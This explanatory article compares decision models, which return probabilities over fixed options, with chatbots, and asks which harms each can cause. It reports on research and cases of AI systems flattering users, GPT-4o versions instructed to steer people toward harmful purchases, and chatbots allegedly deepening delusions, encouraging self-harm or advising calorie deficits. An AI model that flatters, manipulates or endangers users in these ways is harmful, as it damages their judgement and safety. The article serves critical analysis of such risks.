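# Decision models and chatbots: which safety risks disappear when an AI system returns only a decision, and which remain

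## How a decision model differs from a chatbot

A decision model is an AI system that reads a case and returns a choice, a score or a probability over answers that a developer has listed in advance. It writes no text. A chatbot is an AI system that answers people in free text, usually over many turns. Both can run on a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. Until September 2026, a company that wanted such a network to make a decision usually had to ask for it in text and extract the answer from the written reply. That month the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, a language model that returns only the decision. OpenAI, Cloudflare and others released similar products within weeks.

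An AI system can cause harm without writing any text. A bank, for example, can turn down the wrong applicant because of a single number. But much of the worry about AI since ChatGPT has concerned what chatbots write, such as invented facts, bad advice and conversations that become harmful. A model that writes nothing seems to avoid these problems, and Almeida (2026), the founder of TypeSafe AI, says in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev cannot hallucinate. To separate the risks of writing from the risks of deciding, we first need to compare what the two kinds of system compute.

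### One token at a time, or one pass

A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. (A token is a word or a piece of a word; a current model has a vocabulary on the order of a hundred thousand of them.) Software around the network then picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the text that is now one token longer. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds of this. For an input $x$, the probability of a reply made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is the product of the probabilities at each round:

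$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on every token before it, so a wrong word early in a reply becomes part of the input for every later token. A developer also cannot read every possible reply in advance to make sure that none promises a refund or recommends a dose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{300}$, or $10^{1500}$, strings of 300 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to check.

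A decision model skips the loop. The cleanest definition comes from Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* ("System One" is TypeSafe AI's own name for the category). The model receives a state $s$, which is a text or a structured record, together with one or more questions. A question $q$ consists of an instruction, an option set $\mathcal{O}_q$ and, for each option, a sentence that explains when the option applies. The option set is the list of answers that the developer allows for that question; call its size $K_q$. For each question the model returns

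$$\mathbf{p}_q = (p_{q,1}, \dots, p_{q,K_q}), \qquad p_{q,k} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k} p_{q,k} = 1,$$

that is, a probability for every option, all of them from a single run of the network. If the option set has three entries, only three answers are possible, and the developer wrote all three.

The program that called the model compares the probability of the most likely option, $c_q = \max_k p_{q,k}$, with a threshold $\tau$. If $c_q$ is at least $\tau$, the program acts on the answer; otherwise, it hands the case to a stronger model or to a person. Rafe and Das call this arrangement a decision gate. The threshold is in the developer's code, outside the model, and the developer can change it at any time. Whether answers given a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten depends on the model and the task.

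### Four systems that can do the same job

Suppose a company wants software to sort its incoming mail. It could give each message to a chatbot, ask which department should get it, and receive a sentence or a paragraph in reply. A person can read the reply easily, but a program has trouble extracting the department's name because the wording changes from one reply to the next, and some replies will name two departments or none.

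Developers dealt with this by using constrained output, which is text from a generative model that software holds to a fixed format, such as a form with set fields. The network still produces one token at a time, but at each step the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid form, sets the probability of all others to zero, and picks from the rest, so the result always parses. As Rafe and Das point out, though, a well-formed answer does not come with a meaningful probability. If a developer adds a field for the model's confidence, the model generates the digits as text, just as it fills every other field. A fixed form can also include free text, since a field called "reason" can hold any sentence.

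Unlike a chatbot, a decision model returns a probability taken directly from the network's distribution over the options, without generating it as text. The request also has no field that could hold a stray sentence.

The trained classifier is an older kind of predictive model that statisticians or engineers fit to labelled examples for one task. Banks have used such models for decades to score loan applications and flag suspicious card payments. A trained classifier's output looks much like a decision model's, with numbers over a fixed list of labels, but the labels come from its training data. Changing them often means collecting new data and training again, as Ling, Xue and Ye (2026) note in *Jev in the Wild* when explaining Jev's appeal. With a decision model, the developer can type in a new option and get answers the same minute.

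The drawback of this convenience, which is easy to overlook, is that a new question for a decision model comes with no test unless the developer makes one. A bank's classifier, by contrast, is built from labelled cases, and its builders can hold some back to test it.

Decision models also differ less from older classifiers than the marketing suggests. Since at least 2019, researchers have been building classifiers that score plain-language descriptions of labels without training on the specific task. Rafe and Das describe decision models as a continuation of that work, with the addition of a standard format for typed questions and a final network stage trained to produce one distribution per question. An applicant who gets a refusal could not tell which kind of system had scored the application. What researchers and courts have learned from older scoring systems is therefore relevant to decision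 models, perhaps more directly than what they have learned from chatbots.

### Three kinds of question, and one support ticket

Jev answers three types of question, according to the *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's documentation. A choice question asks for one option from a list, and the answer gives the chosen option, the probability of every option, and a single confidence score. A score question asks for a rating on ordered levels, each with its own description, and the answer gives the rating, the probability of every level, and a confidence score. A yes/no question returns only the probability that a statement is true, as a number between 0 and 1. TypeSafe AI calls this type "Noul", short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution of a coin toss. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) attributes this explanation to the company's chief executive. OpenAI's rival service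 has the same three types, named choice, score and predicate, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

*Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a support ticket that reads, "I was charged twice for my subscription. I need a refund today." The company needs to know which team should handle it, how urgent it is, and whether the customer wants a refund.

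A chatbot that receives this ticket writes a reply. It might apologise for the double charge, promise a refund within five working days, and ask for the last four digits of the card. The reply could please the customer, but it could also commit the company to a payment nobody has approved, for a charge nobody has looked up. The company's software would still have to extract the three facts it needs from the reply, which might not contain them.

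A decision model returns something like the following. The numbers are made up for the illustration.

| Question | Type | Option set | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which team should handle this ticket? | choice | billing, technical support, sales | billing (0.94, 0.04, 0.02) |
| How urgent is it? | score | 1 = can wait, 2 = this week, 3 = today | 2.7 (0.05, 0.20, 0.75) |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | yes/no | yes, no | 0.98 |

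(The 2.7 is the average of the three levels, weighted by their probabilities. The confidence scores are left out.)

If the developer has set a routing threshold of 0.90, the ticket goes to billing with no human involved. If the threshold is 0.95, the same ticket with the same probabilities goes to a person. The 0.98 concerns what the message asks for, and the table does not establish that the company charged this customer twice. If a program paid refunds based on that number, the fault would lie in the program, because the developer never asked the model whether the double charge happened.

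TypeSafe AI evaluates all the questions in a request at the same time and independently, so the answer on urgency takes no account of the answer on the team. The company compares a good question to a gut check that a knowledgeable person could settle in a few seconds, and advises developers to break up anything bigger. For a start-up's pitch, for example, it recommends asking separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combining the scores with a formula, instead of asking for one overall rating. This moves part of the judgement out of the network and into ordinary code, where a colleague can at least read the weight given to each score. It also makes the phrase "the model's decision" often imprecise, because in many systems the outcome depends on several model outputs as well as a formula and a threshold that a person wrote.

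### Jev and the products that followed

Almeida announced Jev in a post dated 14 September 2026, though Ling and colleagues date the release to the 15th. Almeida had earlier worked at OpenAI on the methods that made language models good at following instructions, and presents Jev as a break with that work, arguing that chat models became very good but did not bring the expected automation. In the post, Almeida claims that Jev's probabilities are calibrated, but emphasizes speed and price at least as much. By the company's own figures, a request takes 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for leading text-writing models. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free.

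The term "decision model" caught on almost at once. Within a week of the launch, Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, preferred it to "System One model" and credited it to Maggie Appleton. By then imitations were already circulating. One of them, Kev, comes in three sizes and builds on Qwen 3.5, a family of open-weight language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. Rafe and Das also list Laya, decider-2b and Nimble-9B, among others, and mention a community leaderboard that runs 70 open decision models and reproductions of Jev beside the original.

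Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, joined on 1 October. Its *Introducing Clef* (2026) presented two open models, Clef and Clef-flash, and a service for fine-tuning decision models on customers' own data. The company says its models beat Jev on several benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models* (2026). A third model, Clef-omni, takes audio and video as well as text and images, so a developer can ask about a voice recording without transcribing it first (Cloudflare's *Changelog*).

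OpenAI's version is the Decisions API, which lets other companies' software send it questions. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a beta on 6 October and the general release on 22 October, when the limit rose from 200 questions per request to 400. Between those dates, OpenAI connected the service to GPT-Live, its voice system, so that an app can act on a decision while the caller is still speaking. Microsoft also has a decision model, which is discussed in *536*, an episode of the podcast Merge Conflict.

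### What developers use them for

The best early evidence of how people use Jev comes from Ling and colleagues. They searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, as it stood on 22 September, and used AI agents running on GPT-6 Luna to review the results and keep each project that showed Jev doing a concrete task. That left 2,170 projects. Developers had created 1,865 of them in the week after the release, and the other 305 were existing projects that had added Jev.

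In 77% of the projects, Jev judges some attribute of an input. In 52% it scores or ranks things, and in 31% it selects an action. The shares overlap because most projects use the model for more than one purpose. Choice questions appear in 81.0% of projects, yes/no questions in 72.2% and score questions in 45.4%. No field dominates, as the largest of the eight categories, content and expert tasks, has 17.8% of the projects. The largest subcategory is games and simulation, which fits a week when many people were just trying out the model. Projects for safety and governance, such as approving requests or checking for security problems, make up about 8%.

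The paper also counts stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, and finds them heavily concentrated in projects that route requests between models and tools. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about four fifths of the stars belong to projects older than Jev and may have nothing to do with it. In that first week, the new projects gathered 43,750 of the collection's roughly 220,000 stars.

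Ling and colleagues also traced the code of individual programs. One sorts the pages of US tax documents. It uses Jev to identify which official form a page belongs to and which of seven kinds of page it is, sometimes with a narrower follow-up question. It takes the lowest confidence from these steps as its confidence in the form, and pages below its confidence threshold can be set aside for other treatment. Before an AI agent runs a command, another program, pi-jev, uses Jev to check whether the command is destructive, whether it would leak data and whether it goes beyond what the user requested. In the default mode, a worrying answer produces a warning, but the command can still run. In the stricter mode, the program stops and prompts the user to confirm. Jev's output is the same in both modes, so the difference in safety comes entirely from a setting in the surrounding code.

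A third project uses Jev to control a web browser. Jev picks the next operation (click, scroll or type) and the button or field to apply it to. Jev cannot write text, so when it picks typing, the program calls a separate small language model to write the words. A system built around a decision model may therefore still produce free text, and a buyer who hears that the decision model writes nothing should ask what else the system contains.

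Commercial customers report similar uses. Box, a document-management company, uses OpenAI's service to classify business documents and send them to the right next step. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* reports that Box found route selection about five times faster than with the text-writing interface, at equal accuracy. That test covered 30 insurance certificates, too few to reveal a small difference in accuracy. Box sends lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. Datadog, a monitoring company, uses the service to score the risk of commands that AI agents generate.

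It is much harder to tell how often decision models are used on people, for example to rank applicants or assess claims. Ling and colleagues saw only public code on GitHub, so they would have missed an insurer that runs a decision model on its customers' claims. Their data also comes from just one week after launch, and AI agents did the labelling.

### A decision model that writes

Jev is non-generative in ordinary use, and TypeSafe AI promises developers "no text generation", but a program can make it write. One of the first hobbyist projects to do so was Kyle Pena's jevchat, which Willison noted in the week after the launch. Pena's program sends Jev the user's question and the reply so far, with a set of symbols as the options, and Jev chooses which symbol comes next. The program adds that symbol to the reply and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The result is a chat model,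 though Willison calls it a terrible one.

This procedure matches ordinary text generation, as described by the product formula, step for step. Both start with a distribution over what could come next, pick from it, add the pick to the text, and repeat. The only structural difference is that the loop runs in Pena's program instead of the vendor's, which makes it slow. Jev can take many questions at once, but that does not help because the question about the tenth symbol depends on the first nine. At 70 to 500 milliseconds per request, a 500-character reply would take between 35 seconds and a little over four minutes.

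The conversion works in the other direction as well. Take an ordinary language model, show it the ticket and the three teams under the letters A, B and C, and run it once. It yields a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Throw away all of them except the three letters and rescale:

$$p_k = \frac{P(k \mid x)}{P(A \mid x)+P(B \mid x)+P(C \mid x)}, \qquad k \in \{A, B, C\}$$

This is already a crude decision model built on a chatbot's network. Rafe and Das use essentially this readout on the larger generative models in their comparison, alongside the more usual method of asking the model to state its probabilities in a reply. A commercial decision model adds training to improve the probabilities, which may well make them much better, but the network remains the same kind of object.

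Public sources link several of the products to generative models. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists Clef Omni as a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, an ordinary generative model. The Decisions API runs on GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI also sells as a reasoning model that generates text through two other interfaces. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the service as "built with" GPT-6 Luna, which leaves open whether the company altered the network for the purpose. It is harder to tell how far Jev departs from a standard language model. Almeida describes a new architecture and training method, but TypeSafe AI runs the model on its own servers, where outsiders cannot inspect it.

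So "non-generative" describes an interface and the way a program uses it. A customer who writes to a company's support desk cannot turn the ticket sorter into a chatbot, because the customer cannot change the option set or the loop. The developer can change both, so this protection depends on the code around the model. It also does not cover what the network has learned. A company that fine-tunes an existing language model to make decisions starts with what that model learned from its training text, including errors and prejudices. Fine-tuning may correct some of these, but the interface only stops the model from putting them into words and does not correct them.

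## Harms that arise from conversation

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to a friend gets a few sentences back, can argue with them, and can continue the conversation the next evening. Researchers and plaintiffs have traced several kinds of harm to exchanges like this. Some seem to arise because training rewards replies that people like. Others seem to require months of conversation, a human-sounding tone, or replies that can contain anything. A decision model may still cause some harm even though it appears to lack these features, because a single short reply was enough to do damage in one of the best experiments.

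### Training on approval

To turn a raw language model into a chatbot, companies commonly show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a second network, called a reward model, to give every reply $A$ a score $r(A)$, so that the chance of a person preferring $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Suppose two replies are equally accurate and useful, but one agrees with the user and people pick it 60% of the time. The formula scores that reply $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, higher than the other. Training then pushes the chatbot towards agreeing with users, even though nobody at the company asked for that.

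Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a broad form of it, in which a reply affirms the person even while disputing what they said. For example, someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you."

The team first gave 11 language models three sets of messages and counted how often the replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models did so 48% more than human respondents. The 48% appears to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart shows each model's distance from the human rate of 39%. The second set held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts where readers had voted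 that the poster did, so the human rate for this set is zero. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these posts. The third set described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

The Decoder, an AI news site, highlighted a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins and asked whether that was all right. The top human answer explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate. GPT-4o is now an old model, and rates for current models may be quite different.

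Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such replies affect readers. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to receive replies that either approved or disapproved of their side of a conflict. The last two columns show the difference between the groups on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | What they did | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
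| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 804 | imagined a conflict and read one reply, in a warm or a machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| 801 | imagined a conflict and read one reply, labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 800 | discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the approving condition. Yet people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to come back for advice, so a company that trains its model on ratings or tracks return visits has a reason to keep the flattery.

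These effects are large for so little text, but they may somewhat overstate what flattery does. The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of each gap may come from the disapproving replies, which could have made people more contrite than they would have been with no reply. The researchers tried neutral wording, but participants often read it as approval. They also measured only people's intentions right after the exchange, not whether anyone later called the friend.

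The null results are the most relevant to decision models. A warm, human-like tone did not change how far participants' judgement moved. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Two of the three experiments also involved no back-and-forth. Without the tone, the supposed human author and the multiple turns, a person still sees a verdict on their own conduct.

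A decision model can also give this kind of affirmation. A developer could write the yes/no question "Was this person in the right?", run it on the user's account of a quarrel, and show the user 0.93. The user would learn only that they were right, from a source that looks impartial. That appearance may make the harm worse, since participants in the second experiment who saw the adviser as more objective shifted their views more. But a number contains no argument. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and if that omission causes their effect, a bare 0.93 might have less influence. Cheng and colleagues did not test a score on its own.

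Whether a decision model tends to agree with users also depends on its training. Training on cases with known right answers does not reward the model for pleasing anyone. The tendency can return if a company fine-tunes the model on users' thumbs-up ratings or starts from a network already trained as a chatbot, so a developer would have to test for it in those cases.

### Steering a choice

Manipulation differs from flattery in that it steers people toward what suits another party, rather than reinforcing their existing inclinations. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a chatbot can manipulate people, using 233 participants and three versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their instructions.

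Each participant worked through three scenarios, either about purchases or about emotional trouble such as a conflict with a close friend. A scenario had a request from an imaginary person and four options, one good and three harmful. When the request was for a fitness tracker, for example, one harmful option was a product that might not exist, since it was available only on pre-order and had hardly any reviews. Another exceeded the budget, and the third had a low price but came with a subscription that made it cost more in the long run. Participants rated all four options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

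The neutral version was instructed to help. The manipulative version had a hidden target. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points if the participant came to favour one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third version had the same target and a list of tactics from the psychological literature. All three received the participant's personality scores.

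In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to the manipulative version, 41.5% with the version that had the list of tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral one. For purchases, the corresponding figures in the results section are 61.4%, 59.6% and 28.3%. The abstract instead lists 62.3% for the manipulative version and 35.8% for the neutral one. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the gap between the two versions is wide in both sets of figures. Few participants seemed to notice the manipulation. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten of those who had faced a manipulative version mentioned hidden motives, though nobody asked about them. More than three quarters found these versions helpful.

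The purchases were imaginary, which probably made participants easier to influence. The chatbots were also instructed to manipulate them, so the experiment shows that such instructions work but provides very little evidence of how often companies give them.

Sabour and colleagues measured preferences among four fixed options, which is the same kind of output a decision model returns. A shop could word the question so that the tracker with the highest profit margin tends to win, then display "best match: tracker C, 0.91" on its page. The experiment doesn't show how many people would follow that recommendation, because no group received one without a conversation. Its results therefore cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of ten turns of talk. Adding a list of tactics made almost no difference, which suggests that clever rhetoric was not essential. But even the manipulative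 version without the list argued in prose and could fit its arguments to the participant's personality. A bare recommendation cannot address an objection such as "but that's over my budget", and it would likely persuade fewer people.

### Companions, loneliness and delusion

Dependence develops over time, so a ten-turn laboratory conversation cannot produce it, and most of the numbers about it come from surveys. In November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Opinions of the companions varied widely by country, with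 almost half of the Australians who had one rating the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

Those who used AI as a friend were also lonelier. Gallup's researchers warn that the survey cannot show whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI makes them lonelier, or whether something else explains both. An invented example shows how something else could. Of 1,000 young people, 300 have no adult they trust. In that group, 60% are lonely and half use an AI companion. Among the other 700, 20% are lonely and a quarter use one. Within each group, users and non-users are equally lonely, so the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Across both groups, though, 38% of users are lonely, compared with 29% of non-users.

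Confounders of this kind are not hard to find. Gallup's analysis identified the lack of a trusted adult outside the family as a marker of young people with no friendships of any kind. A local news report, *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), describes an international study that tied young people's wellbeing more closely to safety at home, household money and supportive relationships than to online habits. Researchers can adjust survey results only for factors the survey asked about. To learn the effect of the companion itself, they would have to randomly assign who gets one and follow both groups for months.

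The experiments by Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned participants, and the paper's title includes the word "dependence", but they measured whether participants said they would return. Intending to return is a plausible first step towards dependence, but it is far short of dependence itself.

Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries and found that more than a third had an AI companion. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), most of those said they could open up to it more readily than to certain friends or family members. A human-like manner did not change how far people followed advice in the experiments, but it may affect how much they confide in a system, since people do not usually confide when filling in a form.

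A decision model gives a lonely person little to become attached to, because it doesn't reply or recall earlier conversations. Privacy risks remain, however. The model processes everything in a message, which the writer may have written for a friend or a doctor without knowing that software would score it.

The most serious harm attributed to long conversations is that they can reinforce delusions. A chatbot's earlier replies become part of the input for its later ones, so a false belief can grow stronger as the conversation continues. For example, if a user writes that a neighbour is sending signals with the porch light and the chatbot agrees early on, every later reply continues a transcript that treats the signals as real. A memory feature can carry the belief into the next day's conversation. Training that rewards agreement makes the chatbot more likely to agree in the first place.

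There is little experimental evidence on this because no ethics committee would let researchers try to deepen a delusion. Sabour and colleagues screened out people with mental health conditions, and Cheng and colleagues designed their experiments to keep the risk to participants low. The trials therefore leave out the people who may be in the most danger. They also do not show that harm grows with the number of turns. The eight-turn chat had a smaller effect than the single replies, but the comparison is poor because the chat dealt with real quarrels and the single replies dealt with imaginary ones.

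A decision model removes the main cause of the spiral because it adds no sentences to the transcript. A developer could still build a harmful app, such as one that takes a description of the day's events and returns the probability that someone is following the user. A frightened person could check it forty times a day, add details until the probability rises, and take 0.8 as proof. The developer would have to be careless to offer that question, whereas a chatbot user can raise the subject without any developer having thought of it.

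### What the lawsuits allege

The most serious reported harms are allegations made in court filings. Families sued Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, over the deaths of teenagers. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle several of those cases, which leaves open whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, who coordinated their suits but filed them separately. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims. Another complaint is a proposed federal class action over children's data. The other four were filed by or on behalf of individuals, whose lawyers include the advocacy group Tech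 Justice Law. That group and its partners had already filed a dozen complaints in California, many of which are now coordinated in a single proceeding.

One of the October suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, and others concern harm to mental health (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Earlier in the year, a mother sued over her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

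In late 2026, it was still undecided whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible at all for deaths involving its chatbot, which was the central legal question. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in San Francisco who are suing to find out. A court that reaches the facts will have to decide whether the chatbot contributed to a death or whether a person in despair just happened to be using it. The transcripts will help because they record the full exchange, but they don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

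Unlike the families, the states mainly charge that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were harmful. They say the products make users dependent through sycophancy and imitation of human emotion. They also complain that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and that its AI agents, which act on computers by themselves, may commit computer crimes. A vendor of decision models could face the charges about advertising and data just as easily, but a model that returns only a decision could not have produced the alleged encouragement or dosing schedule.

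### Open output, and a helpline bot called Tessa

The epilepsy complaint is the clearest example of what open output allows. A schedule for reducing a medicine contains doses and dates, and a decision model cannot write one. It can still answer a bad question, however. If a developer offers "Is it safe for this patient to halve the dose?" and the model returns 0.92, a patient who acts on that answer is in the same danger as one who follows the same advice from a chatbot. But the developer had to write the question down, so a colleague or a regulator could have found it before any patient did.

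A chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, shows why it is important to control a system's list of possible outputs. According to *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025), the association put the chatbot, Tessa, on its website in February 2022, beside a helpline with human staff. Tessa followed a script to deliver prepared material on body image, and it caused no public controversy for more than a year. On 31 March 2023, the association told its staff that it would close the helpline and move the service to Tessa around 1 June. On 29 May, an activist, Sharon Maxwell, published replies in which Tessa recommended a calorie deficit and weekly weigh-ins, which can harm someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa offline the next day.

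The usual account of what changed is that the company running Tessa had added generative features to the script, so the software could compose answers as well as select them. Reddy and Reddy disagree. They describe Tessa as a scripted system throughout and suspect the cause was a content change or vendor update that nobody reviewed properly. At the time, the association referred to "non-programmed" responses, which fits the generative account better because a pure script can only return what someone has put into it.

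The case is a weak before-and-after comparison anyway. The plan to replace the helpline drew attention to Tessa in the spring of 2023, and critics may have been the first people to test it thoroughly, so the lack of reported problems in its first year does not mean that nobody got bad advice.

If generative features caused the harm, then a fixed list of outputs had been protecting users until the supplier kept the product's name but changed how it worked. A hospital that buys a decision model faces the same risk if the vendor later adds a feature that explains the answer in words. If Reddy and Reddy are right, the fixed list did not protect anyone, because the harmful advice was on it. One harmful entry is enough to make a list of options unsafe, so someone has to reread the list after every change.

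### A voice assistant's next move

The discussion so far has covered decision models that replace a chatbot, but a decision model can also work inside one. OpenAI allows this by linking its Decisions API to its voice system. In a telephone assistant, for example, a decision model could choose the next move from six options: keep listening, answer, ask a follow-up question, offer a product, transfer to a person, or end the call. A generative model would then speak the words.

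Although the decision model writes nothing here, every harm in this section is still possible because the caller is having a conversation. The decision model can contribute to these harms too, since training on approval can affect its choice of actions as it can affect a chatbot's choice of words. Suppose the company trains the decision model on past calls and counts a long call, or a high rating at the end, as a success. The model may then learn to pick the follow-up question instead of the transfer whenever a caller sounds lonely.

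The experiment by Sabour and colleagues used a similar arrangement. Before each reply, the version with the list of tactics had to select one and write a matching message. In emotional scenarios it chose to induce pleasure in 45.8% of its replies, compared with 29.8% for purchases, where it relied more on diversion and justification. Picking a tactic from a list is a choice question, so a decision model could do it in well under a second, and a text model that follows any instruction could write the message.

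An auditor can't rule out much harm to callers just because the decision model in a system of this kind produces no text. The auditor would also need to know what the six options are, what counted as a good call in training, and how often callers who asked for a person got one. These facts can be listed or counted, which makes them easier to check than the tone of a million transcripts.

### A message from a person in crisis

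The other hard case involves a decision model and no chatbot. A helpline receives more messages than its staff can read at once, so it uses the model to estimate the probability that each writer is in danger. If the probability is above a threshold, the message goes to a human straight away. Otherwise, the message waits or the sender gets a standard list of resources.

A system that only flags messages for a helpline's staff cannot flatter the senders or become a companion they grow attached to. The danger lies in the threshold for flagging a message. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 messages come from people in crisis. At one threshold, the system flags 95 of those 100 and 5% of the rest, so staff have 590 messages to read, and the five people it missed wait. At a lower threshold, it flags 99 of the 100 and 20% of the rest. It then misses only one person, but staff have 2,079 messages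 to read, and if there are too few staff, people in crisis still wait because the queue is longer. The model cannot decide how many missed people are acceptable, so the helpline decides when it picks a threshold and hires staff, even if nobody describes the choice that way.

A missed case also leaves fewer traces than a bad conversation. When a chatbot gives someone in despair a terrible answer, a transcript exists, and a relative may find it. A person whose message scored 0.31 sees only that nobody wrote back. (Harm from systems that never chat is a large subject of its own.)

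Conversation would help here. A volunteer who reads "I can't do this any more" can ask what "this" is, and may learn whether the person means a job, a marriage or being alive. A decision model has to score the sentence as it stands. In a conversation, people can also correct a misunderstanding or mention later what they were too ashamed to say at first. There are also hints of a benefit in the study by Sabour and colleagues, where participants moved to the best option in 31.7% of the purchase cases and 28.2% of the emotional ones after talking to the neutral chatbot. A service that drops conversation to be safer also loses these benefits.

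A system can restore part of this without letting a model write. Reddy and Reddy propose a filter for health chatbots that uses a risk score $p$ and two thresholds, $t_{\text{lo}}$ and $t_{\text{hi}}$. The system lets a message through if $p \le t_{\text{lo}}$ and blocks it if $p \ge t_{\text{hi}}$. In between, it asks for a review or a clarification. The filter caught every unsafe request in their tests, but the test messages were synthetic and probably tidier than real ones. A helpline could adapt the scheme by sending messages at or above $t_{\text{hi}}$ to a human at once and answering those between the thresholds with a question that a clinician has written in advance, such as "Are you safe right now?" The model would then score the original message and the answer together. Reddy and Reddy also criticise Tessa for treating each turn separately and so failing to combine warning signs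 across turns. A decision model that sees only the latest message would have the same problem.

The prepared question works only for people who answer it. Someone who writes once and then goes silent may have fallen asleep or may be in greater danger than before, so the helpline needs a rule for how long to wait before a person calls them.

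## What "cannot hallucinate" means when the answers are fixed in advance

A decision model that sorts a helpline's messages can badly misjudge one, but it cannot send the sender a phone number that doesn't exist. Almeida's claim that Jev can't hallucinate rests on this difference. A table in the announcement lists hallucinations as one kind of generated text, alongside chat responses, code and refusals. If the word is used that way, the claim is true by definition because Jev doesn't generate text.

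Researchers often use "hallucination" more broadly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty. The paper traces them to errors in classification. A model that can't separate valid statements from invalid ones will produce some invalid ones, and training and testing make this worse by rewarding guesses over admissions of uncertainty. A decision model only classifies, so on this account it can still make the errors that cause hallucinations, even though it generates no text.

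### Four things people call hallucination

Suppose an airline uses a model to determine whether a passenger can claim a discount after the flight. It can go wrong in four ways, and people have called each of them a hallucination.

| Sense | Example | With a fixed option set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malformed output | a paragraph, where the program expects "yes" or "no" | impossible |
| Invented content | a deadline or a form that the airline doesn't have | impossible, unless someone wrote it into the list |
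| Unsupported answer | "yes", when the input contains nothing about the airline's policy | possible |
| Confident wrong answer | "yes" at 0.97, when the policy in the input rules it out | possible |

Constrained output also prevents malformed answers, but it can still contain invented content in a form's free-text fields. A decision model's advantage is that it prevents this too. Lorica (2026) describes the remaining risk in *Not Every AI Task Needs an LLM*: "a well-formed answer can still be the wrong answer."

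An unsupported answer may turn out to be right by luck, and a model can be confidently wrong with all the evidence in front of it. The remedies therefore differ. A developer can fix missing evidence by supplying it, but can find confident errors only by testing the model on cases with known answers. (Whether a stated 0.97 deserves belief is a question of calibration, the subject of the next section.)

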